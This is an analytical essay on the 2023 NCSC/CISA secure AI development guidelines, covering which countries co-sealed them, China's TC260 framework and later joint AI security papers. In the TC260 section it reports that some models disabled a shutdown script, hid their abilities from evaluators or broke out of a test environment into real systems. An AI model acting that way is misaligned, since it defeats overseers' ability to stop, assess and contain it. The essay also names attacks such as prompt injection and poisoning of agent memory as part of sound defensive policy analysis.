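Trust between intelligence partners explains the core of the coalition, since all five members of the Five Eyes took part, but it explains the rest less well. NCSC and CISA released the guidelines as "TLP:CLEAR", a Traffic Light Protocol marking that lets anyone share a document without restriction, so trust can have mattered only for the drafts and the discussion around them. Nigeria took part through an agency that promotes the technology industry, not through a close intelligence relationship. The Netherlands stayed out although it has such a relationship. In 2018, Dutch and British officials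 jointly exposed a Russian attempt to hack the chemical weapons watchdog in The Hague.

Accusations of state hacking are a more specific obstacle for China and Russia. In May 2023 the seven Five Eyes agencies that later co-sealed the guidelines published two joint advisories. One described spying software that the agencies attributed to Russia's security service, the FSB. In the other, they accused Chinese state hackers of breaking into American critical infrastructure, which China denied. The agencies would have found it awkward to ask either country to comment on a draft about protecting AI systems from attack. The US government was also restricting American investment in Chinese technology, partly because it feared that AI products would improve the cyber capabilities of "countries of concern".

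Yet the British government had brought China to the Bletchley summit in the same month. Ministers and diplomats ran the summit, whereas the agencies that track Chinese hackers produced the guidelines. This may be the main reason China was treated differently. But hacking accusations explain only a few absences, since the Five Eyes had made no comparable public accusations against Brazil, Ireland or Kenya.

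A country's support for earlier joint papers is the best predictor of whether it endorsed the Guidelines. Twelve of the 18 endorsing countries had already backed the October edition of the Secure by Design paper. Of the 15 countries that supported only the declaration, 14 had no national agency behind the October paper. The lead agencies probably began with the contacts they already had. But six countries joined without having backed the October paper, so earlier support wasn't required. The pattern also doesn't explain why CISA was working with those particular countries in October.

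Short notice could have kept out agencies that were willing to join. The drafters were still editing on 30 October, so partners had at most 27 days to approve the finished text. Paul Brucciani, an outside observer, remarked in Professional Security on the "impressive speed" with which the two agencies gathered their partners, which is consistent with this explanation. An agency that needed a minister's signature might have missed the deadline. Spain's new ministers took office on 21 November, and the Dutch held a general election the next day. But Poland swore in a new government on the day of the London launch, and its digital ministry still co-sealed the guidelines.

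Some states may have preferred their own rules. *First AI safety global agreement signed and led by UK's cyber threat* (Nunwick, 2023) quoted Laura Petrone, an analyst at GlobalData, who noted that the guidelines imposed no obligations while the European Union, China and the United States were developing their own rules. Her point gives reason to expect little effect from the guidelines, but it only weakly explains why a state would stay out of them. The United States led the work while developing its own rules. Six EU member states co-sealed the guidelines while the EU's AI Act was still under negotiation, and co-sealing voluntary advice would not have conflicted with the act. The launch post on the NCSC's blog linked to the European Parliament's page about the act.

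A preference for other forums is a stronger explanation in China's case. In September 2026 the foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China had always supported the United Nations as the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026). Guo added that no country or company could find effective solutions alone. President Xi Jinping had announced China's Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a month before the guidelines were published. The guidelines, drafted in London and Washington with selected partners, were a poor match for China's policy.

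China has not applied the policy strictly, though. It supported the British declaration at Bletchley, did not join the statement that governments issued at the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, and co-sponsored an American resolution on AI at the United Nations that year. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) records all three decisions and adds that the Chinese developer Zhipu AI signed the companies' commitments in Seoul. Given this record, it would have been hard to predict whether China would endorse the guidelines if it had been asked.

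### The Netherlands, Spain and the EU's own agency

Political alignment alone does not explain why the Netherlands and Spain stayed outside. Both belong to the European Union and NATO, and both supported the Bletchley Declaration. A Dutch government paper on AI, sent to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, 2025), called for the country to act with European partners and "other like-minded countries", so Dutch policy was evidently not opposed to this kind of cooperation.

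Spain's absence is easier to explain. It had not joined the Secure by Design paper, so it may have been outside the group that the lead agencies contacted first. Its government also held the rotating presidency of the EU's Council in the second half of 2023 and was leading the member states' side of the final talks on the AI Act. This gave the government a lot of other AI work, though its cyber agency would not have done it.

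The Netherlands had belonged to the group since April but did not endorse the guidelines, possibly because responsibility for AI security was divided. The main Dutch guidance on the subject came from the General Intelligence and Security Service (AIVD) rather than the national cyber centre. If the UK's NCSC and CISA wrote to one body and the expertise was in the other, a few weeks might not have been enough for an answer. This is a guess, but it would also explain why two Dutch intelligence services co-sealed a later paper on network devices.

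The European Union's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, also did not co-seal the guidelines, even though the European Union had supported the Bletchley Declaration in its own right. NCSC and CISA include ENISA's *Multilayer Framework for Good Cybersecurity Practices for AI* in their reading list and describe it as a guide for national authorities and others on securing AI systems. All 23 publishers are national bodies, and the OAS network of response teams had dropped out since October. The lead agencies may have decided to work only with national bodies, which would explain both absences without any disagreement over AI.

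### Dutch, Indian and Russian guidance

The Dutch intelligence service, the AIVD, published *AI systems* in February 2023, nine months before the guidelines. In the Dutch text, its communications security bureau, which protects the Netherlands against hacking by other states, described five kinds of attack aimed specifically at AI systems and set out five principles for developers: maintain data quality, validate the data, consider the security of suppliers, make the model robust against attack, and make sure it can be audited.

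All five have counterparts in the guidelines, which is unsurprising because specialists in many countries were reading the same research. The Dutch brochure concentrates on the data and the model, whereas the guidelines also cover incident plans, updates and a provider's responsibilities to its users. The guidelines' reading list includes three German publications but not the Dutch brochure.

The AIVD and the RDI, the Dutch regulator for digital infrastructure, later wrote a brochure on generative AI. They present it as a sequel to the February brochure and to an article they wrote with the Dutch cyber centre in June 2023. They expect generative AI to have a "transformative" effect on cybersecurity and say that organisations will need more expertise and investment to stay resilient. They also adopt the term "general purpose AI" from the EU's AI Act. The security services had grown more concerned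 by 2025, when the paper sent to the Tweede Kamer reported their finding that AI would probably strengthen almost all existing threats to the country.

India has addressed AI security through guidance on software components and through general AI policy. In July 2025 its computer emergency response team, CERT-In, extended its technical guidelines on software bills of materials to AI, so that an organisation can list the models and datasets inside a system. NCSC and CISA had recommended the same kind of record in 2023, in much less detail. The electronics ministry followed in November 2025 with the *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which rely mostly on voluntary measures and existing laws. Like the 2023 guidelines, they are voluntary, but security is only one of their subjects.

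In Russia, a binding order by FSTEC, the federal service that regulates the protection of information, took effect on 1 March 2026. It requires operators of state information systems that use AI to protect datasets, models and model parameters against attack, and it forbids them to pass restricted information to a model's developer. The guidelines cover much the same assets, but they are not binding and advise any provider of AI in any sector. Their nearest equivalent to the ban is a recommendation to apply "appropriate controls" to data that a system sends outside the organisation.

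### China's framework

China has produced the closest equivalent to the guidelines and has updated it every year. Its national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, works under the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main internet regulator. TC260 published the *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* in Chinese and English on 9 September 2024. It said that it wanted to carry out Xi's initiative and promote consensus among governments, companies and others. The framework was non-binding, as the law firm Haynes Boone pointed out in *China Publishes the AI Security Governance Framework* (2024).

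The titles obscure a translation problem. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) explains that the Chinese word *anquan* can mean either safety or security. TC260 uses it for stolen models, false or politically sensitive content, and the loss of human control over AI. NCSC and CISA limited their guidelines to security and excluded tests for safety or fairness. The Chinese document therefore covers far more, and only part of it is comparable to theirs.

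The advice in TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework came closer to the guidelines in the second version, of September 2025. The first version gave separate advice to developers, service providers and users. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a note from a European project that follows Chinese standards, reports that the second arranged the advice by stages in a system's life. The NCSC and CISA had organised their 2023 guidelines the same way. TC260 also introduced five levels of risk, from low to extremely serious, so that regulators could match the measures to the danger. The NCSC and CISA have no such scale, and only tell organisations to treat AI security risks as "critical" where an attack could do serious harm.

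Chinese regulators, like British and American ones, relied in their drafting on the companies they were advising. Sheehan and Singer report that the acknowledgements in the second version include research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

TC260 published the third version, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), on 14 September 2026. Its four sets of practical advice cover research and development, deployment, operation, and use. The guidelines divide the first of these into design and development, and have no separate set for users. Many of the threats are the same:

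- **Hidden instructions.** TC260 warns that attackers can insert malicious commands into a model's input, which is the prompt injection that NCSC and CISA describe.
- **Corrupted data.** Both documents cover training data. TC260 adds the documents and web pages that a model consults later, and the stored memory of an AI agent.
- **Theft of model weights.** Both treat this as a danger. TC260 traces it partly to flaws in chips and in the systems that share out computing power.
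- **Weak components.** Both tell developers to worry about software from outside, and TC260 extends the concern to the plug-ins and skills that agents call on.

TC260's text improves most on the guidelines in its coverage of AI agents. NCSC and CISA gave agents one short item in 2023, while TC260 devotes a nine-page appendix of the Chinese text to managing their risks. It also reports that some models have disabled a shutdown script, hidden their abilities from evaluators, or broken out of a test environment into real systems. NCSC and CISA could hardly have covered such incidents in 2023.

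There are smaller differences in the same direction. According to *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), a report on China National Radio's website, companies should build security into every step from a product's design to its withdrawal. The guidelines barely mention withdrawal. In the same report, Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies described an evaluation system that combines company tests, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. The guidelines don't specify who should evaluate a model. China also has more specific standards. Siddiqui and colleagues cite a 2023 standard on machine learning that calls for testing against attackers with different levels of access, from those who see only a model's inputs and outputs to those who control its internals. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) lists another TC260 document, from September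 2025, on responding to security emergencies in generative AI services.

NCSC and CISA worry about supply-chain components that an attacker has tampered with or a supplier has secured badly. TC260 shares that concern, but it also accuses "individual countries" of using export controls and technological monopolies to cut off chips, software and services. It doesn't name the United States, which has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, but no American agency could have endorsed that passage. TC260 also wants a major role for the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. It treats illegal content as a security failure throughout.

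The two documents have a similar legal status but may have different effects. Wen Yuheng, a law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, described the third version as guidance, but said regulators can use it as a yardstick, in an interview on the Hangzhou news site 杭州网 (*新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine had predicted something similar for the guidelines in the United States. The Chinese prediction has better support. TC260 drafted a plan for the necessary technical standards four months after the first version, and China's standards on labelling AI-generated content took effect in 2025. Ten days after the second version, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading risks. Sheehan and Singer expected China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States would.

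### Whether China's absence mattered

Security Today's *U.S, U.K. and 16 other nations agree on AI security guidelines* called China the "one notable absence" and the world's leading developer of AI. American companies had most of the leading models in 2023, so the second description was wrong, but China was clearly the most important country outside the coalition.

One reason to think China's absence mattered is the spread of Chinese models. Sheehan and Singer argue that China's share of AI development is large enough for its standards to affect the technology everywhere. They also note TC260's warning that a defect in an openly released model can pass into every product built on it. Under the guidelines, the maker of a model should take responsibility for those who build on it, but the Chinese government has not endorsed that advice. A German or Nigerian company using a Chinese model can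 do little except follow the guidelines' advice to treat it as untrusted code.

The second reason is diplomatic. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, warned that Chinese diplomats were campaigning for influence over AI governance, including at a United Nations meeting in May 2026. Two months later, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the United States and China as moving further apart. On this view, a coalition of mostly rich allies left many governments free to look to Beijing for advice. China courted them openly, and TC260 published its framework in English from the start. But Sheehan and Singer thought the second version was meant mainly for readers in China, since TC260 released it at a domestic cybersecurity event rather than at the United Nations a week later.

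Chinese and Western advice may still have converged without a joint document. Siddiqui and colleagues compared 30 Chinese and 14 American documents, from governments and companies, collected in April 2024. They found moderate agreement on cybersecurity, most clearly on preventing the theft of model weights. The security of the surrounding software was covered more widely in the Chinese documents than in the American ones, where only President Biden's executive order and a CISA notice on secure by design mentioned it. The comparison is rough because the researchers judged agreement themselves, without a formal test of consistency, and chose fewer companies on the American side. Even so, it gives little sign that Chinese developers lacked the advice in the guidelines. China Daily, a state newspaper likely to print such a view, quoted an expert as saying that the second version of TC260's framework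 moved further towards international norms.

China's signature would also not have been binding, and its agencies might have asked for changes. A text that satisfied both CISA and TC260 would probably have said less about suppliers, been vaguer about who the attackers are, and taken longer than the few months that the NCSC and CISA seem to have had. China's absence mattered more for practical cooperation. The NCSC and CISA ask providers to share lessons with industry, academia and governments worldwide, which is difficult when the United States and China, the two countries with the most advanced developers, have no regular channel for doing so.

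The United States and China have since begun to talk directly. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported in September 2026 that the two governments had just held their first dialogue on AI, even as President Trump publicly rejected guardrails. But American and Chinese officials had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024, under President Biden.

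## Who signed later joint guidance on AI security, 2024 to 2026

No joint paper on AI security since the 2023 guidelines has included agencies from all 18 endorsing countries. Agencies from at least four countries signed each of nine later papers, published from January 2024 to June 2026. All of the 18 except Chile, the Czech Republic and Nigeria signed at least one of the nine, as did ten countries that had not endorsed the 2023 guidelines.

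| Date | Subject | Led by | Countries | From the 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | Using AI systems securely | Australia | Five Eyes, Germany, Israel, Japan, Norway, Singapore, Sweden | 10 of 11 |
| April 2024 | Deploying AI systems from outside developers | United States (NSA) | Five Eyes | 5 of 5 |
| February 2025 | Cyber risks to AI systems | France | Canada, Estonia, Finland, France, Germany, Greece, India, Ireland, Italy, Luxembourg, Malta, Netherlands, Norway, Poland, Singapore, Slovakia, Slovenia, South Korea, United Kingdom | 10 of 19 |
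| May 2025 | Protecting the data that AI systems use | United States (NSA) | Australia, New Zealand, United Kingdom, United States | 4 of 4 |
| December 2025 | AI in industrial control systems | United States (CISA) | Five Eyes, Germany, Netherlands | 6 of 7 |
| March 2026 | AI supply chains | Australia | Five Eyes, Japan, Singapore, South Korea | 8 of 8 |
| 1 May 2026 | AI agents | Australia | Five Eyes | 5 of 5 |
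| Mid-May 2026 | Lists of the components in AI systems | Germany and Italy | G7 | 7 of 7 |
| 22 June 2026 | Frontier AI and cyber risk | No lead named | Five Eyes | 5 of 5 |

The paper on components came from a standing G7 group, so the table counts all seven members. According to the G7 Cyber Working Group (2026), Germany and Italy negotiated the text. Some agencies also worked in pairs, such as those of France and Germany, which published advice on AI coding assistants in 2024.

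### Which countries kept signing

| Papers signed, out of nine | Countries from the 2023 list |
|---|---|
| 9 | United Kingdom |
| 8 | Canada, United States |
| 7 | Australia, New Zealand |
| 4 | Germany |
| 3 | Japan, Singapore |
| 2 | France, Italy, Norway, South Korea |
| 1 | Estonia, Israel, Poland |
| 0 | Chile, Czech Republic, Nigeria |

The United Kingdom, which had led the guidelines, signed all nine papers but led none of them. Australian and American agencies led three each. The United States signed all but the French paper, and Canada signed all but the one on AI data. The NSA listed itself, CISA, the FBI and the Australian, New Zealand and British centres as co-sealers of the AI data paper. Canada signed the next Five Eyes paper seven months later, so a country's absence from one paper is poor evidence that it has lost interest.

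The group of signatories was already smaller in January 2024, when the Australian centre published *Engaging with Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for organisations that use AI systems. CISA (2024) listed 15 agencies from 11 countries. Thirteen of them had endorsed the guidelines two months earlier, including the Japanese science policy secretariat. The other two were CERT NZ, New Zealand's incident response team, and Sweden's national centre. CISA treated the two papers as companions and encouraged developers to read the guidelines and users to read the Australian guide.

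Eight countries that endorsed the 2023 guidelines did not sign the Australian paper. They included all six that had not backed the Secure by Design paper: Chile, Estonia, France, Italy, Nigeria and Poland. None of these six has since signed a paper led by a Five Eyes agency. Estonia, France, Italy and Poland did sign the French paper, and France and Italy also belong to the G7 group. The ten countries that signed both the guidelines and the Australian paper had all been partners in the Secure by Design paper.

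The NCSC and CISA therefore seem to have made a special effort to widen the group in the autumn of 2023. British ministers probably wanted a broad list of signatories so soon after the Bletchley summit. The Australian centre had no summit to follow up and apparently went back to agencies that had worked together before.

In April 2024, the signatories narrowed to the Five Eyes countries. CISA's *Joint Guidance on Deploying AI Systems Securely* (2024) lists the same seven Five Eyes agencies that had signed the 2023 guidelines, this time with the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center in the lead.

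The December 2025 paper concerns operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and power lines. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence* lists partners from the Five Eyes, Germany and the Netherlands, the same seven countries that published the first Secure by Design paper in April 2023. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists the Australian centre second on its title page, ahead of the NSA and the FBI, so the centre probably shared the lead with CISA.

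The supply chain paper of March 2026 revised a text that the Australian centre had first published without these partners. Seven agencies from the other Five Eyes countries, Japan, Singapore and South Korea worked with the centre on the revision. In *Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), which summarises the changes, the centre attributed the "revision and expansion" to work with the co-sealing agencies. It listed additions including sections on quarantining data before use and on testing whether a model performs as expected.

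No such list exists for the guidelines, so the Australian summary is much better evidence that co-sealing can involve real work on a text, though it doesn't show which agency asked for which change. The Australian centre kept most of the original's structure.

The agencies that signed for the United States varied between documents. The FBI signed all four papers that American agencies joined in 2024 and 2025, but it did not sign the supply chain paper, the paper on agents or the June 2026 statement. CISA did not sign the supply chain paper either, so the NSA was the only American agency to sign it.

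### The French-led paper

ANSSI's analysis of cyber risks to AI, written for the Paris summit of February 2025, had the largest group of signatories since the guidelines. *Sommet pour l'action sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), a press release ANSSI issued the day after the summit, reports 19 international partners. Two were from the Netherlands, so the partners represented 18 countries, or 19 including France.

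Only ten of the 19 countries had endorsed the guidelines. The other nine were Finland, Greece, India, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands, Slovakia and Slovenia. Thirteen of the 19 belong to the European Union, compared with six of the 18 in 2023. The French agency evidently had European contacts that the NCSC and CISA lacked or had not used.

Both the Dutch cyber centre and the intelligence service AIVD signed. This fits the suggestion that divided responsibility for AI security had kept the Netherlands out of the guidelines, but doesn't prove it. ANSSI also cited the AIVD's February 2023 brochure. The Dutch cyber centre signed the December 2025 paper without the AIVD, which makes it still less likely that the Dutch objected to joint AI guidance in 2023.

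India's CERT-In signed the paper prepared for the Paris summit, and ANSSI cited CERT-In's guidelines on software components. India also co-chaired the summit, which gave its officials a reason to support the paper. India has signed none of the other eight papers.

Eight of the countries that endorsed the 2023 guidelines did not sign ANSSI's paper: Australia, Chile, the Czech Republic, Israel, Japan, New Zealand, Nigeria and the United States. ANSSI presented it on 7 February, less than three weeks after President Trump took office, and the American agencies may have had nobody in place to approve it. That would not explain why Australia, Japan and New Zealand did not sign. Politics at the summit does not reliably explain who signed either, since the British and American governments both declined to sign the closing declaration, yet Britain's NCSC signed the paper.

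ANSSI also recruited a wider range of domestic co-signers than the NCSC and CISA had. Five French public bodies co-signed, including the data protection regulator CNIL and the defence ministry's AI agency. The heads of partner cyber agencies met alongside the summit to review their current projects and shared priorities. In the paper, they and ANSSI called for the discussion to continue after the summit.

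Four of the nine "notable absences" that Computing listed in November 2023 have since signed at least one of the nine later papers. Sweden joined in January 2024, and India, Ireland and the Netherlands in February 2025. Brazil, Egypt, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Spain have signed none. India is the only newcomer from outside the European Union, so the later papers did very little to broaden the coalition beyond Europe and US allies.

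### Chile, Nigeria and the agencies with new names

Some 2023 co-sealers have changed their names or their place in government, which can make a country look absent from later papers when it is not. Japan's cybersecurity centre, NISC, became the National Cybersecurity Office in July 2025. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's 2026 paper, *Joint guidance on supply chain risks and mitigations for artificial intelligence*, lists it under the new name, so a search for NISC would miss it. Norway signed the French paper through its National Security Authority, the parent of the cyber centre that had co-sealed the guidelines. CERT NZ, which signed separately in January 2024, has since become part of New Zealand's NCSC.

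In Chile, ANCI has replaced the response team that co-sealed the guidelines. It could have signed any of the seven papers published since January 2025 but signed none. Recruiting staff and enforcing a new law may have left the new agency little time for foreign drafts, but the old team had not signed either of the 2024 papers.

Nigeria's NITDA has kept its name and role, so reorganisation cannot explain its absence from the later papers. If the NCSC or CISA approached it in 2023 partly to include an African signatory, later lead agencies had less reason to invite it. No agency has published the invitations for any of these papers, so NITDA may also have declined some of them.

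The Czech absence is harder to explain. NÚKIB kept co-sealing Australian-led papers on other subjects, so it hadn't stopped working with Five Eyes agencies. It may have had few AI specialists to spare, or the Australians may have seen it as a partner on network security but not on AI.

### The Five Eyes statement of June 2026

*The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026), a statement on frontier AI from the Five Eyes cyber security agencies, is the most prominent of the later papers and the least like the guidelines. Officials from six agencies signed it on 22 June 2026: the heads of the Australian, Canadian, New Zealand and British centres; CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen; and David Imbordino, who runs the NSA's Cybersecurity Directorate. Of the seven Five Eyes agencies behind the guidelines, only the FBI did not sign. The same six agencies had published the paper on AI agents seven weeks earlier.

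The officials addressed their statement to boards and executives in every kind of organisation. It is about attackers who use AI, unlike the guidelines, which help developers protect AI systems. The officials expected frontier models to transform attack and defence, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months". They asked leaders to assess their risks and readiness, put basic security controls first, give their cyber specialists authority and money, and keep up with new threats and guidance.

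They followed this with five practical steps:

1. Limit unnecessary access to systems, and isolate those that don't need to be connected.
2. Install security updates faster, because AI is shortening the time between the discovery of a flaw and its use in an attack.
3. Deal with old systems that no longer receive updates.
4. Restrict who can reach critical systems, and check those permissions regularly.
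5. Test plans for responding to an attack before one happens.

The officials also urged organisations to use AI in their own defence. They admitted that the five steps "are not new", and Reuters' *'Five Eyes' intelligence alliance warns that new AI models pose urgent cyber* (2026) called the statement light on details. The clearest link with 2023 is the demand that secure by design and secure by default become standard practice, "not an aspiration". Three years after the Secure by Design paper, its leading supporters evidently thought most manufacturers had not yet adopted it.

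The officials gave no reason for keeping the statement to five countries. The closest they came was a final remark that their partnership is "deep and transparent" and that sharing threat information is critical to their collective security. A possible reason is that the five governments knew things about the newest models that they could not share more widely. Reuters linked the warning to official concern about Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, and reported that the US government had ordered Anthropic earlier that month to suspend foreign access to Mythos models. NCSC NZ's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* says that the New Zealand centre was accessing frontier models and working with their providers.

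Convenience is a simpler explanation than private knowledge for why only the five countries signed. Six officials who already dealt with each other constantly could approve three pages much faster than 23 agencies could, and they were telling readers that delay was dangerous. Private knowledge might explain why the five agreed so quickly that the matter was urgent, but it doesn't explain why others could not sign, since the published text contains nothing secret and very little that is technical. Germany's BSI or Singapore's agency would have found almost nothing in it to question.

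The small group drew at least one mild complaint. Muncaster (2026), in *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats*, quoted Graeme Stewart of the security company Check Point, who agreed with the warning but wanted "a global coalition on cyber collaboration" to write a best-practice guide. The NCSC had described the 2023 guidelines in much the same terms. Stewart was talking about protecting businesses in general, not securing AI systems, but his comment suggests that people in the industry did not think the 2023 partners were still a coalition.

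### Whether the coalition shrank

In order of date, the nine papers had signatories from 11, 5, 19, 4, 7, 8, 5, 7 and 5 countries. The number did not decline steadily, and the largest group signed 15 months after the guidelines. The median was seven, the same number as for the first Secure by Design paper. The guidelines' list of 18 countries was unusually long compared with most earlier and later papers, so a smaller group in 2024 was partly a return to normal.

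Agencies from the United States kept participating after the change of government in January 2025, joining six of the seven papers published after that month and leading two of them. Partners that joined fewer papers also kept working on AI security. Singapore's agency, for example, issued its own guidelines on securing AI systems in October 2024.

Most of the lists reflect the lead agency's existing contacts. France brought in European neighbours, the Australian centre added three Asian partners to its supply chain paper, and Germany and Italy worked through the G7. Each group also had some connection with its paper. A European agency preparing for a European summit would naturally ask other European agencies, and Japan, Singapore and South Korea all have large electronics industries with an interest in supply chains.

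The paper on AI agents is the main evidence for a real loss of signatories. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May with partners from the Five Eyes only. According to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic artificial intelligence services*, it advises developers, vendors and operators on how to design, develop, deploy and operate agents securely. The 2023 guidelines address nearly the same readers and stages but barely cover agents.

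The NCSC and CISA, which had promised to review the 2023 guidelines regularly, both signed the new paper on AI agents, but 13 of the 18 countries behind the guidelines did not. AI agents are as relevant to Germany, Japan and Estonia as to the Five Eyes, so this was the obvious paper for the 2023 partners to write together if they had still been working as a group. Developers in the 13 countries can still read the advice.

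Later guidance on agents involved even fewer countries. In October 2026, *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents* (Townsend, 2026) reported that NIST, CISA and the NSA had issued ten voluntary practices for organisations whose AI agents misbehave, with no foreign partner. NIST writes standards mainly for American users, so this may have been a domestic project from the start. It would still not have counted towards the aim in CISA's 2023 Roadmap of producing more of its AI guidance with partners abroad.

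On balance, the lists of signatories fit a loose network of agencies better than a shrinking coalition. The network's core is very stable, while other agencies join or drop out depending on who leads the guidance. The six newcomers of November 2023 had the least secure place in the network, and Chile and Nigeria did not belong to the European Union or the G7, through which they might have returned.

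### The British code and the ETSI standard

The United Kingdom sought wider agreement through a standards body instead, which probably explains why the NCSC led none of the nine papers. On 31 January 2025 DSIT, the science ministry, published its voluntary code of practice, based on the guidelines. The ministry wanted the code to become a standard at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), whose members include companies, governments and universities.

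Sotiropoulos writes in *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* that the code would be the basis for a global technical specification, TS 104 223, and that the ministry would also submit the guide to ETSI. Officials at the NCSC, which had led the 2023 guidelines, reviewed each version of the guide.

ETSI published the specification in April 2025, which one of its committees could approve by itself. ETSI then turned the text into a full European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. This required a vote by national standards bodies across Europe, which must adopt a European Standard as a national one. Advice that came partly from the guidelines has therefore reached the official standards of countries such as Spain and the Netherlands, whose cyber agencies had not co-sealed the guidelines.

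Companies must follow the standard only if a law or contract requires it. But a buyer can write a numbered standard into a contract much more easily than 20 pages of general advice. The code has 13 principles divided into detailed provisions, and Sotiropoulos suggested that organisations could use the guide to plan tests of their compliance.

The guide also covers organisations that the guidelines largely left out. Sotiropoulos worked through four kinds of case: a chatbot built on someone else's model, a fraud detection system, a company that provides a large language model, and a small organisation that develops an openly available one. The examples include a local council that answers questions about planning applications and a rural organisation that advises farmers on crops and pests. Readers in countries that mostly buy AI systems from abroad would recognise more of their own situation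 in the guide than in the guidelines.

A European Standard does not show that governments have endorsed its contents in the way the 23 agencies endorsed the guidelines. Standards bodies vote on it, many of them private associations, and a cyber agency may have had no part in its country's vote. The ministry wanted the standard to be "global", but ETSI cannot require countries outside Europe to adopt it, though they can use the text. Chile and Nigeria did not write the standard, just as they did not write the earlier guidance.

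In the British guide, Sotiropoulos listed the 2023 guidelines among 16 references and credited them only to the NCSC, not to CISA or the other partner agencies. The same list includes Singapore's own guidelines and the NSA-led paper of April 2024. The guide does not explain how an outsider could verify that a company meets each provision, because standards bodies write such tests in a separate process.
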